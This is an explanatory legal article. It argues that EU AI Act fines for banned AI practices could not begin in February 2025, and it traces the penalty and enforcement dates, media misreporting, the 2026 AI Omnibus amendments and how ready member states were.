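# The mistaken claim that EU AI Act fines began with its bans in February 2025

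## What the law says about the bans, the fines and their dates

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few AI practices, puts duties on companies that make or use riskier systems, and provides for fines for breaking its rules. These provisions take effect in stages over several years. The bans came first, on 2 February 2025, and many reports wrongly stated or implied that from that day a company using a banned system risked a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

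The claim that fines began with the bans is mistaken. The bans bound companies from 2 February 2025, but the articles on fines applied only from 2 August 2025. In the 181 days between, no authority could fine a company under the AI Act for a banned practice. The August 2025 date also needs some care, because the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* puts the start of enforcement of the bans at 2 August 2026.

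### Entry into force, application, enforcement and penalties

Much of the confusion comes from four terms that sound alike. Entry into force is the day a regulation gains legal existence in the legal orders of the EU and each member state, according to *What is the difference between 'entry into force' and 'date of applicability'*, a page by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA). The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, twenty days after its publication, but almost none of its duties applied that day.

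A provision's date of application is the day from which it has legal effect. The AI Act has different dates for different chapters, though a short regulation may have only one.

Enforcement means that a public authority investigates a breach, orders a company to stop, or punishes it. Under the AI Act, this is mainly the job of market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check AI systems, and for some systems the job of the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Penalties are the fines and other sanctions imposed at the end of that process. They need their own legal basis, which in the AI Act is Chapter XII. A company can therefore breach a rule that already applies while no authority has the power to fine it.

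The European Commission also uses "into force" loosely. On one timeline, it lists 1 August 2024 as the date the Act entered into force, then writes that the majority of the rules "come into force" on 2 August 2026, which is the date they begin to apply.

### What became illegal in February 2025

Article 5 makes up the whole of Chapter II. As the legislators adopted it in 2024, in the wording of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's reprint, it contains eight bans:

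- (a) manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm;
- (b) exploiting a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour, again with significant harm;
- (c) social scoring, where the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to the behaviour;
- (d) predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits;
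- (e) building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV;
- (f) inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- (g) sorting individuals by their biometric data to deduce their race, politics, union membership, religion or beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation;
- (h) identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, outside three narrow purposes such as the search for a missing person.

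Bans (a) to (g) cover selling a system as well as using it. Ban (f), for instance, applies to both the developer of emotion-reading software and the employer who uses it on staff. Ban (h) covers only use for law enforcement, so it mainly affects police forces.

Article 4, on AI literacy, also began to apply on the same day. It required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough for their work. It had the early date because it is in Chapter I, with the definitions.

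### Article 113, step by step

Article 113 sets the dates. The 2024 text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, first covers entry into force and then gives the general rule that the Act "shall apply from 2 August 2026". That date applies to every provision unless one of three lettered exceptions sets a different one.

Point (a) makes Chapters I and II apply early, from 2 February 2025. The reports had this right, and Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, also describes the bans as in place since that day. But neither chapter contains a fine. Article 5 has eight paragraphs, most of them about police use of biometric identification, and none sets a penalty for a breach.

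Point (b) brings a second group of provisions forward to 2 August 2025. The group includes Chapter V on general-purpose AI models, Chapter VII on governance and Chapter XII on penalties, "with the exception of Article 101". Chapter XII has three articles. Article 99 covers fines under national rules, Article 100 covers fines on EU institutions, and Article 101, which keeps the general date, covers fines on providers of general-purpose AI models. The group also includes Article 78, on confidentiality, but the rest of Chapter IX, including its section on enforcement by authorities, keeps the general date. Point (c) sets a later date, 2 August 2027, for certain high-risk systems and does not affect the bans.

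An authority could not have fined an employer under the AI Act in March 2025 for using AI to read its staff's emotions. Article 99(3), which sets the fine for a company's breach of Article 5, did not apply until 2 August 2025. The authority might not have existed in March either, because member states had until the same August date to designate their authorities. Comparing points (a) and (b) of Article 113 is enough to show that the claim about February is wrong, without guidance or case law.

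The claim is wrong only about fines under the AI Act. Article 5(8) leaves intact any prohibition in other EU law that a banned practice also infringes. A company that scraped facial images from the internet could be fined under data protection law in February 2025, just as it could before the AI Act existed.

### Why the legislators put the bans first

The legislators deliberately left a gap between the bans and the fines. *Recital 179* (European Commission) explains that they wanted the bans to apply early because they considered the risk from certain uses of AI unacceptable. They also accepted that the bans would have their "full effect" only once governance and enforcement were in place. Recitals are numbered statements in the Act's preamble that help courts interpret the articles but create no duties themselves.

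Even before regulators could enforce the bans, the legislators wanted them "to have an effect on other procedures, such as in civil law". Courts can hear civil cases between private parties without waiting for a market surveillance authority. The recital gives no examples, but an employee might, for instance, ask a court to make her employer switch off a system that infers emotions from her voice, or a customer might refuse to pay for a scoring tool, arguing that the contract was for something illegal. Whether either would win depends largely on national law, since Article 5 sets no damages and no procedure for claiming them. Still, a company that ignored the bans took a real legal risk from 2 February 2025, even though it could not yet be fined.

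The penalties came later because the member states had to write them. Under the recital, governments should lay down their rules on fines, notify them to the Commission and have them working properly "by the date of application of this Regulation", which the recital's opening sentence gives as 2 August 2026. The penalty provisions should "therefore" apply from 2 August 2025. On a literal reading, the legislators were giving governments a year to prepare. The European Commission is stricter, listing the adoption of national penalty laws among the tasks for 2 August 2025, but neither reading allows for fines in February 2025.

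### How large the fines can be

Article 99 has three tiers of fines, set out in full in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99 Penalties*. Breaching the bans carries a fine of up to 35 million euros or, for an undertaking (broadly, any body engaged in business), up to 7% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. The limits are 15 million euros or 3% for breaches of certain other duties, including the transparency rules and the duties of providers and users of high-risk systems. Supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to the authorities carries a fine of up to 7.5 million euros or 1%.

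For most companies the higher of the two figures counts. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), including start-ups, the lower one does. If T is the annual worldwide turnover in euros, the ceiling for a breach of the bans is:

- for a large firm, the greater of 35 million and 0.07 × T;
- for an SME, the lesser of 35 million and 0.07 × T.

The fixed sum of 35 million euros equals 7% of turnover when turnover is 500 million euros. A large firm with a turnover of 1 billion therefore has a ceiling of 7%, or 70 million euros. For a firm with a turnover of 200 million that is too big to count as an SME, 7% would be only 14 million, so the ceiling is the fixed 35 million, or 17.5% of its turnover. SMEs are subject to the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of 10 million has a ceiling of 700,000 euros. Anyone who warned such a start-up in February 2025 that it risked a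 fine of 35 million euros was wrong about both the amount and the date.

These are maximum amounts. In each case the authority must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, how far it cooperated, and any fine another authority has already imposed for the same conduct. Article 99(1) requires each member state to set the rules for fines in its national law, and in some countries a court rather than a regulator will impose the fine.

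None of the three tiers of fines covers the AI literacy duty, although that duty began on the same day as the bans. A member state could still penalise a breach, because Article 99(1) covers infringements of the Act in general, but the 2024 text set no EU-wide maximum for that penalty.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Omnibus replaced points (a) and (c) of Article 113 and added a point (d), but it did not change the general date or point (b), which governs penalties. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that Chapter XII still applies from 2 August 2025, except for Article 101. The Omnibus is best known for postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027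 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Under point (a), the eight original bans still apply from 2 February 2025. The Omnibus added bans on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent, and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. These bans apply from 2 December 2026. The Omnibus inserts them as points (ba) and (bb), while the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists them together as a ninth prohibited practice.

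| Date | What begins | Do the bans apply? | Do the penalty provisions apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force of the Act | No | No |
| 2 February 2025 | Chapters I and II: definitions, AI literacy, the eight original bans | Yes | No |
| 2 August 2025 | Chapter XII, except Article 101 | Yes | Yes, Articles 99 and 100 |
| 2 August 2026 | General application, including Article 101 | Yes | Yes, all three articles |
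| 2 December 2026 | New bans on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material | Yes, old and new | Yes, all three articles |

The Omnibus kept the maximum fine for breaching the bans at 35 million euros or 7% of turnover. For small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown SME status but are not yet large, it capped fines in the other two tiers at the fixed amount or the percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. A small mid-cap with a turnover of 100 million euros now faces at most 3 million euros for breaching a duty in the middle tier, down from 15 million, but still faces up to 35 million for breaching a ban.

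The AI Office also gained the power to fine over the AI systems that it alone supervises, chiefly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group and those within very large online platforms and search engines. It can apply the Article 99 ceilings directly, and it can use the middle tier for provisions that Article 99 does not list, including the AI literacy duty. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which gives the old and new wording, shows that this duty is now weaker. Companies must take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

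## How news outlets and law firms reported the February 2025 date

Around 2 February 2025, when the bans took effect, some outlets wrongly reported that regulators could already act or that companies already faced fines. Others gave the maximum fine of 35 million euros but not the date from which anyone could impose it. A smaller number, mostly lawyers and specialist journalists, correctly reported that fines could start only in August. These articles show what kinds of publication printed the error, but they are not a random sample, so they cannot show what share of the coverage was wrong. They also don't show how many readers believed the error or acted on it.

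### What the Commission announced

On Monday 3 February, the European Commission published a short press release, *First rules of the Artificial Intelligence Act are now applicable* (2025). According to the release, the first rules "started to apply" the day before. It lists the definition of an AI system, AI literacy and a "very limited number" of prohibited uses. The Commission also promised guidelines on the definition and the bans. The release does not mention fines, penalties or enforcement.

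The release was therefore accurate and was not the source of the claim about fines. But it did nothing to prevent the mistake, because it did not mention that the penalty provisions would take effect six months later.

### False statements

On the evening of 2 February, the technology news site SiliconANGLE published *The EU is now enforcing the AI Act, banning high-risk AI systems* (2025). The article said that the deadline gave regulators "the power to erase entire products" and that "it's only now that regulators have the power to clamp down". No regulator gained such a power under the AI Act that day, and many countries had yet to decide which regulator would hold it. The headline also mislabelled the banned systems as "high-risk". The Act allows high-risk systems that meet certain conditions, and it classes the banned ones as "unacceptable risk".

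An undated Tech Monitor article from the same few days described the deadline as "granting regulators the authority to enforce bans". National Technology News' *Landmark EU AI rules come into force amid Trump tensions* said the EU "has begun enforcing" its law and mentioned the maximum fine shortly afterwards.

Those three made claims about enforcement, but two others made claims about the fines themselves. Barlaman Today's *EU Enforces Landmark AI Act That Imposed Strict Rules, Penalties* (2025), published on 3 February, said that "Companies now face fines of up to EUR 35 million". An unsigned and undated post on a legal blog, *EU AI Act enforcement penalties go into effect from Sunday*, said that "enforcement penalties under Article 5" would take effect on 2 February. This was wrong because Article 5 contains no penalties, and the article that does contain them did not yet apply.

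### Statements that left out the date

It was correct but incomplete to write in February 2025 that the Act provides for fines of up to 35 million euros for using a banned system. A reader of an article about a ban that began on Sunday would naturally assume that the fines began on Sunday too. The statement "Companies now face fines" was false, because the fines had not yet begun.

Law firms mostly avoided this mistake, though some did not make clear when the fines would start. DLA Piper's *EU AI Act's ban on Prohibited Practices takes effect* (2025), dated 4 February, says that a breach of the bans "may result in fines of up to EUR35 million". Its summary of what would follow on 2 August 2025 mentions the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models and the Commission's planned guidance on reporting serious incidents, but not that the penalties would also begin to apply that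 day. Pillsbury cited the right provision, warning of "substantial penalties under Article 99(3)", but did not add at that point that Article 99(3) had no legal effect yet.

Jones Day's *EU AI Act* (2025) is harder to classify. The firm writes in its section on risks that violators "face significant penalties", and gives the maximum penalty but no date. Two paragraphs later, it correctly lists penalties among the rules that take effect on 2 August 2025. The key takeaways at the end repeat the maximum, again without a date. Readers could therefore work out when penalties began from the full alert, but not from the takeaways alone.

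Journalists made the same omission. In *EU AI Act explained*, a guide published by the start-up news site Sifted on 3 February, Coulter (2025) wrote that companies caught using banned AI "risk fines of up to €35m". Like DLA Piper, he presented 2 August only as the date for general-purpose AI and didn't mention the penalties. He also called the bans "legally enforceable", which is defensible if it means that a civil court could apply them, but few readers of a business guide would read it that way. In *Europe's AI Act starts to take effect*, an undated piece for GZERO Media from the following week, Nover told readers what companies could no longer do "as of Sunday", then immediately added, "The penalty is steep".

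The opening of Jackson's *EU AI Act* (TechRepublic, 2 February 2025) comes closest to being false. Jackson wrote that the first requirements were binding and that businesses ignoring them "are at risk of a fine" of up to 7% of turnover. The present tense suggests that the risk already existed. The requirements she meant also included AI literacy, for which the Act set no EU-wide maximum fine. Coulter handled that point better, noting that the literacy duty had no fixed set of penalties.

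### Accounts that gave the right date

The correct date was available before the bans began. On 31 January 2025, De Boel, Mithal and colleagues told Wilson Sonsini's clients in *The EU's AI Act Starts to Apply as of February 2, 2025* that the first enforcement actions were "expected for the second half of 2025". They did not base this on the penalty chapter. They reasoned that nobody would be ready to act sooner because member states had until 2 August to set up their enforcement regimes. They advised companies to use the first half of the year to close any gaps in compliance. That advice was a little relaxed for the bans, since a company still running a prohibited system in March was already breaking the law.

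Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* has the most exact wording because it gives the penalties a separate date from the bans. The firm described the Commission's guidelines of 4 February as useful clarity ahead of the "penalties regime for these practices coming into force on 2 August 2025".

Andrews was the clearest among journalists. Her article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, was *First EU AI Act provisions now in effect*, written on or shortly after 6 February. She explained that national authorities would be appointed on 2 August and "given the regulatory power to issue fines". But near the end of the article she wrote, without giving a date, that any company using AI in the prohibited ways "faces a fine".

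Other articles contradicted themselves more openly. *EU Bans AI Systems That Pose Unacceptable Risk*, an undated piece on the site Techstrong AI, began by reporting that the EU had "kicked off enforcement" on Sunday. Two paragraphs later, it said that organisations "aren't likely to face fines until August". The month is right, but fines before then were legally impossible, not just unlikely. Tech Monitor reported that regulators now had authority to enforce the bans, then cited a TechCrunch interview in which Rob Sumroy, head of technology at the law firm Slaughter and May, said the fines would not be enforced for some time.

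### How the mistake arose

News outlets changed the Commission's wording as they passed on the news. The Commission wrote that rules had "started to apply". On the same day, EUbusiness reran much of the Commission's text under the headline *EU's first artificial intelligence rules enter into force* (2025). Agence Europe, part of the specialist Brussels press, also wrote in *First rules of AI Act come into force* (2025) that the rules "came into force" on Sunday. This loose way of saying that the rules now bound people did little harm. But "in force" is very close to "enforced", and SiliconANGLE moved from one to the other within a single article. It wrote in its first sentence that requirements "have now come into force" and in its headline that the EU is "now enforcing" them. The site knew that the Act had already gone into force in August 2024, so it needed another explanation of what was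 new in February and settled on the regulators' power to act.

The layout of the Act also makes the mistake easy, because the starting dates are at the very end, apart from both the bans and the fines. A writer who looks up a ban and then its penalty has no obvious reason to read on. The size of the fine also made it tempting to report. Barlaman Today, National Technology News and Techstrong AI all pointed out that it exceeds the maximum under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, whose fines most businesses already knew about.

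Some of the coverage was also copied. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared facts, since every reporter had the same law to describe. Tech Monitor and Techstrong AI both described the ban on predicting crime from profiles or personality traits as a ban on prediction from appearance. SiliconANGLE wrote of "facial features", and ID Tech, a news site about digital identity, listed "predictive policing based on physical appearance". Four outlets are unlikely to have made that error independently. ID Tech also listed the same five banned uses as Tech Monitor, in the same order. SiliconANGLE and Techstrong AI both misdescribed the ban on exploiting vulnerable people as a ban on systems that "attempt to profile" them.

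Some outlets openly drew on others' reporting. Barlaman Today credited CNBC for its description of the law, Techstrong AI reused a remark that a software executive had made to CNBC, and Tech Monitor credited TechCrunch for the Sumroy interview. These credits do not show that CNBC or TechCrunch started the error. Barlaman Today credited no one for its sentence about companies "now" facing fines, and the material Tech Monitor took from TechCrunch was a warning that fines were some way off.

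Copying also tends to remove qualifications. ID Tech reported that, according to experts, "initial enforcement may be measured". Regulators did not have the power to fine, but a reader would conclude from this that they did and planned to use it gently.

### Later misdatings

The same confusion recurred at each new date in the Act's timetable. In August 2025, when the penalty provisions began to apply, Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported that the whole Act came into force on 2 August. That was a year after it actually had, and six months after the agency had reported the first rules coming into force. The article also attributed the new duties for general-purpose models to Article 5, which contains the bans. Three days later, The Law Reporters' *End of Unregulated Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the EU was making history "by enforcing" the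 Act.

Several articles treated February 2025 as the start of enforcement. Silicon Canals' *EU's new AI Act enforcement begins today*, a story of uncertain date that a news aggregator excerpted, said that "Today's enforcement covers only the top tier". Digital Watch's *EU AI Act enforcement begins, reshaping startup compliance landscape*, also undated, said that the Act's "first enforcement provisions" entered into force on 2 February 2025, although the two chapters that began to apply that day contain none. COINTURK FINANCE's *EU AI Act Enforcement Challenges Startups Across Europe* said that enforcement started "today", on 2 February 2025, but the site apparently published it around March 2026. It cites the same survey as Silicon Canals, in which more than 60% of small technology companies felt unprepared, so it is probably a late rewrite of that story or of a common source. COINTURK FINANCE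 is a minor site and weak evidence of what most people read, but its article shows how an old error can be repeated as news.

By August 2026 some outlets were treating the bans, or the Act itself, as new. A Romanian headline by Marin (2026), in *Inteligenţa artificială intră într-o fază critică în Europa*, links the changes of 2 August 2026 to the regulation's entry into force, which had happened two years earlier. Paul (2026), in *EU's AI Act goes live*, published in the Indian magazine Business Today, listed social scoring, emotion recognition at work and the other original bans among the Act's rules without mentioning that they had applied for eighteen months. Paul also wrote that Europe's era of unregulated AI had shifted that day, much as The Law Reporters had announced its end a year earlier. Techzine's *The EU AI Act gets serious on August 2* said that certain AI systems had been banned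 "since February". The bans had applied since February 2025, but a reader of an article about August 2026 would take this to mean February 2026.

Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) was precise about what would begin on that date. It relayed the Commission's announcement that "enforcement will also begin for prohibited AI practices" and did not suggest that the bans themselves were beginning. In its February 2025 release, the Commission had written only of rules that applied, but it put enforcement in the title of *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) appeared the same month. By the Commission's account, SiliconANGLE's headline was about a year and a half early.

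The new ban on non-consensual intimate material began to apply on 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a newsletter on AI law, announced the ban and gave the maximum fine directly beneath it. Presenting a ban and a fine together had misled readers in February 2025, but it was accurate this time because the penalty provisions had already applied for sixteen months.

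## When a banned practice could first be fined

The penalty provisions began to apply on 2 August 2025. The better reading is that fines became legally possible then, but only in countries that had passed the necessary national law, and most governments were behind schedule. Some lawyers argued that fines would have to wait until 2 August 2026, and the European Commission now gives that date for the start of enforcement.

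### The case for August 2025

The Commission at first gave August 2025 as the start date for both enforcement and penalties. It wrote in its February 2025 guidelines on the bans that the rules on governance, enforcement and penalties "become applicable on 2 August 2025". Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2025) quotes the passage.

Others read the law the same way. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU's bans on unacceptable AI uses will be left to private enforcement*, reported for the news service MLex that public enforcement would begin six months after the bans. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a briefing by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, described a six-month "interim period" in which the bans were mandatory but penalties did not yet apply. In early 2026, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also said the bans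 became enforceable on 2 August 2025.

The guidelines cannot settle the matter because they are non-binding. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU Court of Justice. The guidelines were also initially a draft. In a cover note to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), officials said the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once every language version was ready. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, all the translations have been available since 29 July 2025, four days before the penalty provisions began to apply.

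### The case for August 2026

On 6 March 2025, Simmons & Simmons set out the main argument for the later date. The argument has two parts, one about investigations and one about fines.

The power to investigate comes from Article 74, in Chapter IX on market surveillance, which lets national authorities use the powers in the EU's 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation against AI systems. Article 74 had no early start date, so it applied only from 2 August 2026. The firm concluded that until then authorities would not be entitled to investigate companies, "still less sanction" them.

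The firm argued that Article 99 only requires member states to make rules on penalties and does not itself allow anyone to impose a penalty. It put the deadline for those rules at 2 August 2026, the date given by a literal reading of Recital 179.

DLA Piper's lawyers had similar doubts in August 2025. On the firm's blog, Technology's Legal Edge, they first wrote that the penalty regime had taken effect and authorities "may impose administrative fines". A few paragraphs later they warned that, without national enforcement measures, the Act does not clearly give regulators the power to impose the penalties in Article 99. A client who read only the first passage would have thought every EU regulator could start fining that month. Unlike Simmons & Simmons, the lawyers put the deadline for national rules at 2 August 2025.

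### What Articles 99 and 74 allow

Article 99, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII Penalties*, supports part of the Simmons & Simmons argument. Paragraph 1 requires member states to "lay down the rules on penalties" and ensure that they work. Paragraph 3 makes a breach of the bans "subject to administrative fines" up to a maximum, but it names no authority and sets no procedure. Since some countries leave fines to the courts, it would be unclear without a national law whether a regulator or a court should decide the case. In July 2026 the AI Omnibus added "administrative fines" to the measures listed in paragraph 1, but it still left member states to make the rules.

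Some countries may have been able to impose fines before August 2026. Article 99 does not require a government that has already passed its penalty law to wait a year before applying it. Paragraph 2 requires governments to notify their rules "at the latest by the date of entry into application", which sets a deadline rather than a starting date. The legislators also expressly postponed the fines in Article 101, on general-purpose AI models, but not those in Article 99.

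The lack of investigative powers is a more serious problem. *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, lists the powers in the Market Surveillance Regulation. They include demanding documents, entering premises, inspecting without notice, ordering a product off the market and imposing penalties. An authority without these powers would struggle to prove what an employer's software does. But it might not need them if the company advertised the banned feature or an employee handed over the evidence. A national law could also give the authority powers of its own.

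Because Article 74 did not apply until August 2026, a fine before then would have been harder to impose and easier to challenge, but not impossible. A company fined in October 2025, for example, could have credibly argued in court that its government had acted ahead of the EU timetable, and only the Court of Justice could have settled the question.

### How the Commission came to date enforcement to 2026

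The Commission changed its public position within months. A copy of the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* printed in October 2025 gives 2 August 2026 as "the date when the enforcement of AI Act will start". The Commission did not propose the AI Omnibus until November 2025, so its amendments cannot explain the change. The FAQ's answer gives no legal reasoning and does not mention the different date in the February guidelines.

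The European Commission's timeline lists the prohibitions among the rules whose enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, "at national and EU-level". On 3 August 2026, the Commission announced that its AI Office and national authorities had started enforcing the Act the day before. It said the AI Office was responsible for enforcing the bans for systems that it alone supervises, the European Data Protection Supervisor for systems that EU institutions use, and national authorities for the rest.

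The Commission also opened a complaint tool, through which people and companies can report suspected breaches by providers that the AI Office supervises.

Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* said that enforcement "formally begins for everything already in force" on that date, including the bans. In January 2025, Wilson Sonsini had expected the first enforcement actions in the second half of that year. It later wrote that the Commission had become formally entitled to enforce the rules on prohibited practices on 2 August 2026.

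For the AI Office, the 2026 date is correct, because the Omnibus gave it the power to fine over AI systems. For national authorities, that is when Article 74 and the other enforcement provisions began to apply. But the Commission has not written that a national fine before that date would have been unlawful, and its timeline still lists national penalty laws as due by 2 August 2025. Its statements are good evidence of when it expected authorities to start work, but weaker evidence of when the law first allowed a fine.

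### Which countries were ready

Denmark was the first member state to pass a law implementing the Act, on 8 May 2025, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade site. It named the Agency for Digital Government as the lead authority, alongside the Data Protection Authority and the Court Administration. PPC Land does not describe the penalties. If the Danish law also provided for fines from August, Denmark is the most likely place where an authority could have imposed one in 2025.

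*Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the national authorities, found that most member states were behind schedule one week before the August 2025 deadline. Some had not announced which authority they would use, while others had chosen one but not put the choice into law. Just before the deadline, Kroet explained in the Euronews article *Is Europe ready to police AI?* that countries still needed laws to set the penalties and empower their authorities. Artur Bogucki, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told her that the delays were unsurprising. Governments had to set up several bodies and write a system of sanctions while competing with technology companies for staff who understood AI.

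Countries were still slow to designate authorities in 2026. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a European Parliament briefing published that March, reported that the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 member states. Each country's contact point is also a market surveillance authority, so the list gives a rough measure of readiness. A fuller count by artificialintelligenceact.eu on 17 June 2026 found that nine countries had designated both required types of authority, one for market surveillance and one to oversee the bodies that assess high-risk systems. Another twelve had made some progress, such as proposing a law or appointing one authority, and six had designated none.

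These figures count authorities rather than penalty laws. A government can name a regulator long before its parliament agrees on fines, so fines may have been possible in fewer countries than had an authority. Countries also chose different kinds of regulator. Nine, including Germany and the Netherlands, had given enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators by April 2026, according to Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026).

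Ireland, for example, did not publish its bill until 4 February 2026, six months after the deadline. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the bill would create an AI Office of Ireland by 2 August 2026 and divide enforcement of the bans among existing regulators. The Workplace Relations Commission would handle emotion recognition at work, and the Central Bank banned practices in the financial services it regulates. In August 2026, the European Commission was still reminding governments that effective enforcement depended on properly designated and resourced authorities.

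### Fines on EU institutions

Fines on the EU's own institutions did not depend on any national parliament. Article 100 lets the EDPS fine them up to 1.5 million euros for breaching the bans, and Article 70 makes it their competent authority. Both articles applied from 2 August 2025. If an EU agency had used AI to infer its staff's emotions that autumn, the EDPS would have had a clearer legal basis for a fine than most national regulators had against a private employer.

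However, the EDPS was not ready to use the power. Its March 2026 plan listed "applying administrative fines" among the procedures it still had to establish in 2026 and 2027. The EDPS also warned that it needed more staff and money to supervise hundreds of AI systems across about 80 institutions and agencies. The Commission's 2026 date for enforcement covers the EDPS too, although Article 100 had already applied for a year by then.

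### Investigations and fines up to 2026

At least two member states began investigating possible breaches before the penalty provisions applied. MLex's *Two EU countries probe AI Act's bans, but legal challenges loom*, published before August 2025, reported that they were looking into six potential violations. This is weak evidence against the view that nobody could investigate before August 2026, because the authorities may have relied on national powers or on the companies' cooperation, and the headline refers to looming legal challenges.

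No fine is publicly known to have followed. In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum wrote that authorities had announced no enforcement or other regulatory action over the bans. That is compatible with the MLex report, since authorities often investigate without announcing it. The Commission's announcement of 3 August 2026 also mentions no earlier fine or case, though it was about the start of enforcement, not past cases. Neither source covers the months up to December 2026, so a more recent case is possible. Official figures should eventually follow, because Article 99(11) requires each member state to report its fines and any related court cases to the Commission every year.

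### What the bans did before anyone could fine

A company that broke the bans in spring 2025 still risked a civil case. The European Commission described the prohibitions as "directly applicable as from 2 February 2025", meaning they bound companies without any national law. They could also have direct effect, which lets people rely on a rule of EU law in a national court. The law firm Paul, Weiss advised clients that affected people could immediately seek an injunction, a court order to stop the practice.

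Fines under data protection law also remained possible. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, authorities had already used the GDPR against some of the practices that Article 5 now bans. The EDPS (2026) likewise noted that data protection authorities were regulating AI through guidance and enforcement before legislators had finished the AI Act. But a breach of Article 5 alone is not enough for a GDPR fine. The authority must show a breach of the GDPR itself, for example that the company had no legal basis for processing the data.

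### One employer at three dates

Suppose a call centre runs software on its employees' voices to infer when they are bored or angry. This falls within the ban on emotion recognition at work. According to Paul, Weiss's summary of the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers inferences about particular people from biometric data. It does not cover software that detects tiredness or pain, because these are physical states rather than emotions. The exception for medical and safety uses is narrow and does not extend to general wellbeing. The ban applies even if the employer bought the software years ago, since the Commission confirms in its FAQ that the bans cover all systems, whenever they reached the market.

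In March 2025, the employer is breaking the law, but nobody can fine it under the AI Act. An employee can ask a court for an injunction, and the data protection authority can investigate under the GDPR.

If the employer switches the software off in June 2025, an authority almost certainly cannot fine it later for what it did in March. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, and the AI Act's penalty did not yet apply in March 2025. The article concerns criminal offences, but courts can treat severe administrative fines as criminal for this purpose, and a fine of up to 7% of turnover would probably qualify. The rule requires both fair warning and a penalty that already applied, so it would not be enough for an authority to argue that the Act had been public since July 2024.

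If an employer keeps using the software after penalties apply in its country, an authority can fine it for that later use. Under Article 99(7), the authority must consider how long the breach lasted, but it is unsettled whether that can include the months before penalties applied.

If the employer breaches the ban in September 2025, whether it can be fined depends on the country. Where national law already provides for fines, the employer risks one, though it could object that Article 74 does not yet apply. The authority could also wait until August 2026, investigate with its new powers, and then fine the employer for the September 2025 breach. That would probably be lawful, because the penalty existed at the time of the breach and only the investigative powers are new.

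In a country without a penalty law, nobody can fine the employer in September 2025, and a law passed in 2026 probably cannot apply retroactively to that month. Article 99(3) is a weak basis for punishing anyone because it sets only a maximum fine and relies on national rules for the rest, though the government could argue that it already applied and the penalty therefore existed.

In September 2026, Article 74 applies, and the Commission agrees that enforcement has begun. If the software runs on a general-purpose model from the same provider, the AI Office is responsible, and it does not need a national penalty law. Otherwise a national authority is responsible, and a country that still lacks a penalty law or a regulator cannot fine the employer.

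### The bans that began in December 2026

Unlike the earlier bans, the two that the AI Omnibus added, on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material, exposed companies to fines for conduct from the day they took effect, 2 December 2026, at least where the AI Office was responsible or national law was in place. By then, the penalty provisions and the investigation powers of Article 74 both applied, and the AI Office already had the power to fine.

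Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out that the February 2025 guidelines do not cover the new bans. Companies therefore had less official advice on the limits of those bans. A country that divides enforcement of the bans among several regulators, as Ireland planned to, also has to decide which regulator will handle the new ones.

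## The separate timetable for general-purpose AI models

Companies that provide general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind chatbots, have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them for breaches until 2 August 2026. For these companies, February 2025 is therefore a year and a half too early as the start date for fines, and correcting it to August 2025 still leaves it a year too early.

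This timetable covers only a company's duties as the provider of a model. If the same company sells software that infers employees' emotions, that software is an AI system subject to the bans, which have earlier dates and higher maximum fines.

### Why the dates differ

The duties are in Chapter V, which Article 113 applies a year before the general date because, according to Recital 179, the technology was advancing and spreading quickly. The legislators also wanted codes of practice ready by 2 May 2025, so that companies could show in time that they were complying. The European Commission says it published the GPAI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide by independent experts, in July 2025, after that deadline and only weeks before the duties began.

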